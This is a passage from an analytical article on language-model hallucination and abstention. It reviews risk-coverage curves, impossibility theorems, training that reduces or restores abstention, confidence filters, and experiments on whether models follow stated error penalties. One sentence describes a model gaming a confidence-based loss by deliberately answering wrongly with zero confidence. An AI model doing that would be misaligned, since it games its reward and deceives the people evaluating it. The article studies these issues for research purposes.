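| Most confident | 19 | 1 | 20% | 5.0% |
| Second | 17 | 3 | 40% | 10.0% |
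| Third | 13 | 7 | 60% | 18.3% |
| Fourth | 8 | 12 | 80% | 28.8% |
| Least confident | 3 | 17 | 100% | 40.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. A developer who withholds the 40 least confident answers moves along this curve from 100% coverage to 60%. This removes 29 wrong answers and 11 right ones without adding to the model's knowledge. The best coverage depends on the error penalty, L. With L = 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model should answer the first three groups. With L = 3 it should answer only the first two, and with L = 9 only the first.

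A developer can also lower the curve itself, either by improving the confidence scores or by giving the model more right answers.

| Coverage | Original risk | Same answers, better confidence scores | Ten more right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 18.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 28.8% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

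Better confidence scores help only if the model declines to answer some questions, while more knowledge helps even at full coverage, when the model answers every question. The two improvements look identical at 60% coverage, so evaluators could not distinguish them by measuring only at that level.

Models are hard to compare when they differ in coverage, the share of questions they answer. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, but the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Withholding answers at random also lowers the share of all questions answered wrongly. If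 40 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, randomly withholding 40 answers would leave about 24 wrong ones, but 40% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal coverage.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Several mathematical results seem to limit how many errors developers can prevent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explicitly warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, despite its title. Its bound is an earlier version of the one based on the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training text with at most one arbitrary fact per document, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, and far more possible falsehoods than facts. They also assume that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.

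As with the later bound, developers can escape this one by giving up calibration. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning than before, and they connect this with the drop in hallucination that such training brings. They also suggest letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built only from its training text. The bound weakens without the assumption that all unseen facts would turn up equally often on average. The correction term then grows with the size of the training text, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that for a large enough corpus the bound rules nothing out.

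*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different method to prove the broader claim that, for some set of correct answers, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. The paper treats a model as any program that always returns an output, and the truth as a function that gives one correct output for each prompt. It numbers all the prompts and all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model. It then defines the correct answer to each prompt to differ from the output of the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer instead differs from the outputs of all models up to that number, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model 5, for example, is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt.

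This proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. It therefore shows that every model fails in some possible world, which is a weaker claim than that every model fails on the questions people ask in ours. Xu and colleagues do give real tasks that no model with limited computing time can complete. One is to list every string of n characters made from two letters, and for n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion. But a lawyer's request for a precedent is nothing like this, and they acknowledge that their theory does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power.

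Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. They concede that a model doesn't hallucinate in the ordinary sense if it never answers, but add that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. A program that holds an accurate list of capital cities and declines all other questions never states a falsehood, but it isn't a general problem solver.

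*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the strong claim and adds a result about undecidable problems, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that must say yes or no, as the theorem requires, will be wrong infinitely often. The paper's proof that every model fails infinitely often has a gap. It chooses which model to contradict at prompt k using k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model on the list only once. Xu and colleagues' construction does not have this problem.

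Even infinitely many errors may not matter in practice. If users send prompt 1 half of the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on, a model that is right on prompts 1 to 20 and wrong on the infinitely many others will fail only about once in a million uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data and a suitable training method, developers can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. That seems right as an answer to Xu and colleagues, but it offers developers little immediate help. The theorem assumes nothing about how answers to different questions are related, so the data might have to cover nearly everything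 users will ask.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that a model can abstain when uncertain, and that knowing its limits can be easier for a small model. For example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

| Claim | Main assumptions | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala: a calibrated model makes up rare facts | Arbitrary facts, no abstention or lookup | A less calibrated model that abstains or looks facts up |
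| Xu and colleagues: every model fails infinitely often in some world | Any computable truth, no outside information | Abstention, tools, and errors too rare to matter |
| Suzuki and colleagues: errors can become arbitrarily rare | Enough good data, known distribution of prompt lengths | Errors on infinitely many prompts |
| OpenAI: a model can avoid errors by abstaining | The model can tell when it is likely to be wrong | Many right answers lost |

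All four claims can be true at once. No model can answer every possible question correctly, but a model can avoid stating falsehoods if it is allowed to decline. The disagreement is over whether declining counts as failure. For a given product, that depends on how many useful answers the model withholds by declining, which developers have to measure because it cannot be derived from a theorem.

### Training that makes abstention worse

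Some training increases hallucination while improving accuracy. In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Since every problem had a solution, abstaining never earned a point.

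Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax, and count any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination. In one problem, someone had erased a number from a row of consecutive integers, and the task was to find it without being told where the row began. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

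Shi and colleagues tried to repair the damage by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. On these, the model earned the point only by answering "I don't know." The table compares standard training with training on this mixture.

| | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School mathematics right | Competition mathematics right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
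| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The repair worked well on the three larger models and took little computing time, about 150 hours on a high-end chip for one of them. The smallest model became only slightly more cautious and lost accuracy on the competition problems, though the losses in the last column are uncertain because that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model became cautious when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. When the share was 50%, Llama declined 98% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

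Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also made them decline unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This evidence is incomplete because all five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so the researchers did not check whether the model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions would still answer ordinary ones. The models may also have learned to refuse some questions needlessly, because two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the altered problems used in training and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable questions.

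### Training to abstain, or filtering afterwards

Other developers train models to abstain on questions they would get wrong. R-Tuning first tests the model on the training questions, then teaches it to say "I don't know" to those beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is an error penalty of L = 1. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training to keep models from abstaining too often or too rarely.

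Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a simpler alternative, which leaves the model alone and filters its answers by a confidence score. Any advantage at equal coverage must come from giving better answers or from choosing better which ones to withhold. They separate the two with a formula:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r is the risk, c is the coverage, and r₀ is the share of answers that are wrong when the original model answers every question. G_ans is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the invented example of 100 questions, a filter at 60% coverage corrects nothing and withholds 40 answers, 29 of them wrong. The risk is 0.4/0.6 − 0 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.725, or 18.3%, as in the table.

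Zhang and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions, without search. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined. The share was 59.5% for a filter based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, and 84.6% for one that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied. So TruthRL was no better than the second filter at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points.

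This result suggested training for accuracy alone and leaving abstention to a filter, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). In training, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1. In use, a separate program scores each answer and withholds it if the score is below a chosen cutoff. The table gives average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. In each row, the two filtered models have the same coverage as the model trained to abstain. Their filter is a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal numbers and was trained on answers marked right or wrong.

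| Method of abstention training | Its risk | Original model with filter | TAPS with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the original model with no further training. TruthRL did much better, and TAPS beat it by only a small margin. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with the three versions of TruthRL that Zhang and colleagues trained. Its average advantage of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse.

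The stronger argument for TAPS is that it lets developers control coverage. The three versions of TruthRL gave an abstention −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above (1 + a)/2. These rewards should therefore have produced thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, but coverage differed by less than five percentage points between the versions in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, Llama on a set of questions about obscure subjects, the version with the highest reward for abstaining answered the most questions. With a filter, a developer can change coverage by moving the cutoff, and so can use the same model for applications that need different levels of caution, such as legal work and a pub quiz.

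Like the training that caused the hallucination tax, TAPS never rewards abstaining. This does less harm here because the filter, not the model, decides when to abstain. Still, accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially Llama's, and Zhang and colleagues had to fit the probe again for each newly trained model. Sampling several answers multiplies the computation needed, while the probe takes little computation to run but needs a supply of marked answers. A developer must also choose the filter's cutoff using past questions, and a cutoff that gives 60% coverage on trivia may give very different coverage on case law.

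### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train the model itself to state how likely it is to be right. Suppose the model states a confidence q and loses (q − 1)² if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is p, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance expects to lose 0.21 if it says 30% and 0.57 if it says 90%, so bluffing doesn't pay.

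This loss is also lower for a model that gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. In the example of 100 questions, a model that stated 60% confidence every time would lose 0.24 on average. If it stated the true rate for each group of 20, from 95% down to 15%, it would lose only 0.15. Rewarding a low loss can therefore improve the curve, provided the developer also rewards right answers. Otherwise, a model could avoid any loss by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

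Zhang and colleagues say that a filter could use confidence scores from models trained to reason about their uncertainty, as in work by Damani and colleagues. They tested four other confidence signals but not this one, so their results do not show whether it would beat the probe.

### Long answers

A model can avoid errors in a long answer by leaving things out. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with several rewards for reinforcement learning. One reward was 1 if a judge model found every sentence supported and 0 otherwise. The judge used a supplied document if there was one and general knowledge if not. Another reward used a checklist, specific to each question, of the points a good answer should cover. Two other language models wrote the checklist items and a third merged them. The required points were worth 0.8 in total and the optional ones 0.2,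 but the optional points counted only if the answer covered every required one.

The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
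| Half support, half checklist | 49.9% | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone more than doubled the share of fully supported answers, but probably mainly because the model said less. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 7.8% per claim would leave 20.6% of answers with 19.4 claims free of errors. The same rate would leave about 50% of answers with 8.6 claims free of errors, which is almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured. The equal mixture of support and checklist was more useful, because the model made nearly as many claims as before and its error rate was about 3.9% per claim by the same rough calculation.

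The mixture worked less well on Qwen3-4B, where it raised the share of fully supported answers only from 21.4% to 25.8%. Wang and colleagues prefer the reward in the last row, which adds a small bonus when a judge prefers the new answer to the untrained model's. Only this reward improved on both original models in support and in two other tests, one of them creative writing. Rewarding support alone had cut Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, a drop that a hallucination test would not measure.

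None of the rewards helped with biographies written from memory, where almost no answers were fully supported. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited information about the people. These rewards can train a model to say less or to use a document better, but they can't add facts the model lacks, such as a date.

### Search

Search can supply the date, so it can improve the curve rather than only move the model along it. In *HALLUHARD*, search halved the average rate of unsupported claims by Claude Opus 4.5. But search can also change how often a model answers, so an evaluator who reports only the error rate may wrongly conclude that search made the model worse. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions without search and gets 15 wrong, then answers 90 with search and gets 18 wrong. Its error rate over all questions rises from 15% to 18%, but its risk, the share of its answers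 that are wrong, falls from 30% to 20%, and its right answers increase from 35 to 72.

The theorems limit search less than they limit most other measures. Xu and colleagues say their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside information as it works, though they consider it an open question how well this scales. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a text it has been given, because a developer could check each claim against the text and discard the answers that fail. Models still make such errors when they summarize texts, so developers could probably prevent more of them than they do. However, checking adds cost and delay, and the checker will also make mistakes.

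Mohsin and colleagues argue that retrieval also has limits, since a prompt holds a limited amount of text and irrelevant passages compete with useful ones. More basically, the precedent a lawyer wants may not exist, and a model that finds nothing must still either guess or abstain. The statistical analysis in the preprint *Why language models hallucinate* therefore covers models both with and without search.

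### What an outsider can find out

A law firm can't get GPT-5-mini without its later training, so it can't measure how many errors that training prevented. Comparing it with the older o4-mini doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two are different models. The published counts also don't show which model would make fewer errors if both answered the same share of questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 56.5% of those wrong. At that share, o4-mini would have gotten about 44% wrong if it had kept all its right answers, and about 79% wrong if it had withheld answers at random. GPT-5-mini's error rate falls between the two. Determining which model does better would require a confidence score for each of o4-mini's answers.

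An outsider can add a safeguard to a finished model. Şenol (2026) did this in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* for eleven models, including GPT-5.5, using only prompts. The model first lists the information it needs to answer a question, then rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions with step-by-step prompting to 8.9%. The share of questions answered fell from 100% to 87.6%.

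Part of the reduction of about a third in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions, since withholding the same number of answers at random would have brought wrong answers down to about 11.5%. Risk, the error rate among the questions answered, fell from 13.1% to 10.3%. Only 31% of the abstentions prevented a wrong answer, and the other 69% withheld a right one. The method therefore lost about 2.2 right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 raised coverage only to 94.5%, so the user has limited control over the trade-off.

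A firm that can't see inside a model can also ask it the same question several times and withhold answers that vary. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of this check. By changing how much agreement it requires, the firm can draw a risk-coverage curve from its own past questions. If the model already abstains from some questions, the curve stops at the model's normal coverage, because the check cannot recover answers that the model never gave.

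If such a filter removes half the errors with drawbacks the firm accepts, the developer could have removed at least that many by building in the same filter. The firm learns much less from a filter that fails, because the developer may still be able to prevent those errors by fitting a probe or retraining the model, neither of which the firm can try.

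## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

A law firm that can't retrain a model can still tell it how serious a wrong answer would be, and so can an examiner. Kalai and colleagues say that a question has an open rubric if it makes clear how errors and abstentions affect the score. An examiner can also deduct points for errors under a closed rubric, but the model isn't told the penalty, so it can't answer more cautiously when the penalty is higher.

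In their experiment, the rule follows the question in square brackets. For an error penalty of L = 3, the rule is to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, with an abstention counted as 75% correct. The rule includes the correctness threshold, t, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the penalty. For L = 0, the rule is never to abstain and to make a best guess. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) later reused the same wording.

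### Four models and a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and tried each model with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

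Each cell below gives the average points per question, first without the check and then with it.

| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

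The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who chose between systems by accuracy would reject the check. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. Under a closed rubric, the score at L = 1 is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14%, so the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. The ratio was least favourable for Gemini, which lost 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. The check is therefore worth using on all four models if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

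With open rubrics, the check improved every score in the table, and Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. A developer who used any of these scores to decide whether to keep the check would keep it.

At L = 0, however, the rule forbids abstaining, so the researchers replaced the check by prompting the model to pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in the third column come from having two attempts to choose from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one unchanged check helps at every penalty, although it is fair to let a system change its method when the rule changes, since the rule determines which method to use. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one, and the researchers didn't adjust for the extra calls.

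Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and the fourth, Vempala, declares no competing interests. OpenAI has an interest in a scoring rule that favours abstaining, because GPT-5-mini often abstains. The authors have published their code, and GPT-5 does not come first in any column of the table, so there is no sign that they chose the test to favour the company's models. An independent replication with the same four models would still be useful.

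### What the rule does without the check

Telling the models how the test worked also raised their scores by itself. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. For Grok and Claude, adding these two sentences to the prompt helped about as much as the consistency check did under the closed rubric.

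At higher penalties, the models improved but still scored below zero. In the next table, the scores without the rule are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded closed-rubric results above. The scores with the rule come from Kalai and colleagues, as Moon quotes them.

| | L = 3, no rule | L = 3, rule stated | L = 9, no rule | L = 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
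| GPT-5 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule recovered more than half the loss for every model except Gemini at L = 9. But a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher than all four models at both penalties.

These scores also put a lower limit on how often the models were wrong. If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share r of those answers wrong, its score at L = 9 is c(1 − r) − 9cr, or c(1 − 10r). Claude had the best score, −1.01, so at least about 20% of its answers were wrong, and more if it skipped any questions. For Gemini the minimum is 25%. A model that answered only when it was more than 90% likely to be right would be wrong less than 10% of the time. All four models were wrong at least twice as often as that, but the scores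 don't show whether they overestimated their chances of being right or gave too little weight to the threshold.

### Telling a model to guess

A user can also make a model abstain less. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, the figure fell to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

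The model therefore gave 61.7 more answers per 100 questions, but only 5.8 more right answers. If its other answers did not change, about 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the rule. The model had been good at choosing which questions to decline. An instruction to guess helps a user only if a wrong answer harms them less than about a tenth as much as a right answer helps them.

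The older o4-mini already answered nearly everything, so it had little room to change. Its accuracy was 20.6% without the rule and 20.2% with it, so GPT-5-mini was now ahead by 1.6 points. A closed-rubric accuracy test can't show whether a model scored low because it was cautious or because it didn't know the answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have abstained on more questions that it could have answered. It abstained on about 33% of the questions under the closed rubric, and its accuracy rose by 9 points when the rule was to guess. Again assuming that its other answers stayed the same, at least 27% of the added answers were right, even if it then answered every question. That share is below the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1, so abstaining on such questions would usually be the right choice at that penalty or a higher one.

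### What it means to follow a threshold

GPT-5-mini's response to being told to guess is a clear case of user steering, but it shows only that the model can switch between two modes. A firm that wants more caution for a court filing than for a first look at a problem needs finer control. Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold, t. As t rises, such a model should abstain more, starting with the questions it is least sure about.

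A high abstention rate is not enough to show this. In the earlier invented example, 100 questions are split into five groups of 20, and the model gets 19, 17, 13, 8 and 3 right. The table gives the total score for three policies if the model can identify each question's group.

| Stated threshold | Follows the threshold | Always answers only the best group | Always answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
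| 50% (L = 1) | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| 75% (L = 3) | 24 | 16 | −60 |
| 90% (L = 9) | 10 | 10 | −300 |

The policy in the third column never has a negative score, but it declines 80 questions whatever the threshold is. An evaluator who tested only at the 90% threshold could not distinguish it from the policy that follows the rule.

Nobody can directly observe the probability a model assigns to its answer being right, so Moon tests two consequences of following the threshold. If stating the threshold doesn't change that probability, a compliant model should never answer a larger share of questions at a higher threshold, or decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. A model can pass both tests without being compliant, as the policy in the third column does, but a model that fails either one is not following the threshold consistently.

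### A format that changed more than the threshold

Moon, an independent researcher, tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at three stages of training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts added a line to the rule of Kalai and colleagues, telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. Its last three rows are for other open models that Moon tested.

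| | Rule only: 50% | 75% | 90% | Rule and extra line: 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 54 | 59 | 88 | 89 | 92 |

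At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on abstention when the line was present, and made the 12 models abstain slightly less when it was absent. Even when the prompt stated no rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. An evaluator who had run only the prompt with the extra line might have reported that the models responded strongly to the penalty.

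The models also failed the second test. Under the rule alone, with five thresholds from 50% to 99%, the models' responses to an average of 13.5% of questions followed a pattern that no fixed set of beliefs could explain, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one. The final version of OLMo 3 did this on 40% of questions. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's belief about its chances of being right, which the experiment can't rule out.

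With the extra line, such reversals were rare, so nearly constant abstention could be consistent behaviour by a model whose estimated chance of being right is below 50% on almost every question. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when the rule made it answer those questions, it was right on 32% of them. Declining them all was therefore better than answering them all, but it could have done better by choosing which ones to answer. On the same 500 questions, a separate program used the models' own assessments of their answers to make that choice. At the 50% threshold, it selected an average of 46% of the questions to answer, and 71% of those answers were right.

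A good score doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question under the rule for L = 3, clearly better than abstaining on every question, because it answered many questions correctly and abstained on a useful share of the rest. But its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, as the table shows, so it would have done much the same under a different value of L.

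### Giving the model its own probability

A model could fail to follow a threshold because it cannot accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be correct, or because it doesn't compare that likelihood with the threshold. To distinguish these causes, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and then asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

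On Moon's measure of responsiveness, a model scores 1 if it follows the rule perfectly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The 12 small models averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, because a model whose choices shift gradually around the right threshold might score only 0.22, or 0.05 if the shift is more gradual. Even so, an average of 0.037 means the stated threshold barely affected the models' choices. Some of the models also seem to have partly substituted their own opinion of the answer for the probability they were given, weighting the two about equally.

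When the prompt left out the actual question and described only "a quiz question" with a candidate answer, the average rose to 0.18, and the three versions of Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models can apply the rule to some extent as an arithmetic exercise, but mostly don't when the prompt includes a real question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the real question. But when they had to judge their own chances of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

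### Evidence that confidence controls abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) conclude that models do use their confidence when they abstain, although the results so far could suggest otherwise. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. One option was often easy to exclude, such as "Golden Gate" among the possible winners of an engineering award.

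The experiment had four phases. In the first, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave its choice. They first used 1,000 other questions to adjust these probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy. They also asked the model how confident it was. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the alternatives, which included the question's difficulty, its topic and how easy it was to find relevant text.

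In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly by activation steering, which alters the numbers in a model's internal state and is not available to users. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it preferred it only weakly. They averaged Gemma's internal state over each group and subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference one. Adding this difference to Gemma's internal state on new questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

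This is causal evidence that something in that internal state controls abstention, but it is less certain that it is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 12% in one group and 27% in the other, so the difference between the groups' internal states may partly represent how ready the model is to answer, regardless of its confidence. If so, it is less surprising that adding this difference reduced abstention.

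The prompt in the second and third phases also warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model may therefore have abstained because every option looked wrong, rather than because it was unsure. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their conclusions apply to models that were already willing to abstain under this prompt.

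The fourth phase comes closest to an open rubric. The model had to choose an answer, rate its confidence, and give the answer only if its confidence was above a threshold stated in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues report that the models used their confidence to follow this policy, and abstained more as the threshold rose. The models did not follow it exactly. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model with a sensible estimate of its chances should have answered every question.

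### Penalties that changed almost nothing

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much less adaptation. The stated scoring in their test, RiskEval, is 1 point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. They gave the test to ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

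At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even though their stated confidence was not that high. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decision to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to their stated confidence. They divide scores by 1 + L so that the largest penalties don't dominate the results. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, GPT-5-mini's adjusted score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The scores would have remained negative because the models were also overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 89%, though it got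 more than half of the questions wrong.

So the stated confidence was inaccurate but still more useful than the models' own decisions. But on GSM8K, the program slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over all penalties, because its stated confidence was only about 81% on problems it nearly always solved. Wang and colleagues also point out that stated confidence may not be the model's real estimate, so a decision that looks inconsistent could follow from a better internal signal.

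### Why the results conflict

The four studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Questions | What the prompt asks for | Effect of a higher threshold or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models | Short factual answers | An answer or abstention, with t stated | More abstention in all cases but one |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four models, mostly large | Multiple choice | A choice, a confidence rating, then a comparison with t | More abstention, but not at the right level |
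| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, small to large | Hard exams and school mathematics | A best answer and a confidence level, with L stated but not t | Almost none |
| Moon | Mostly small open models | Short factual answers | An answer or abstention, with t stated | Almost none |

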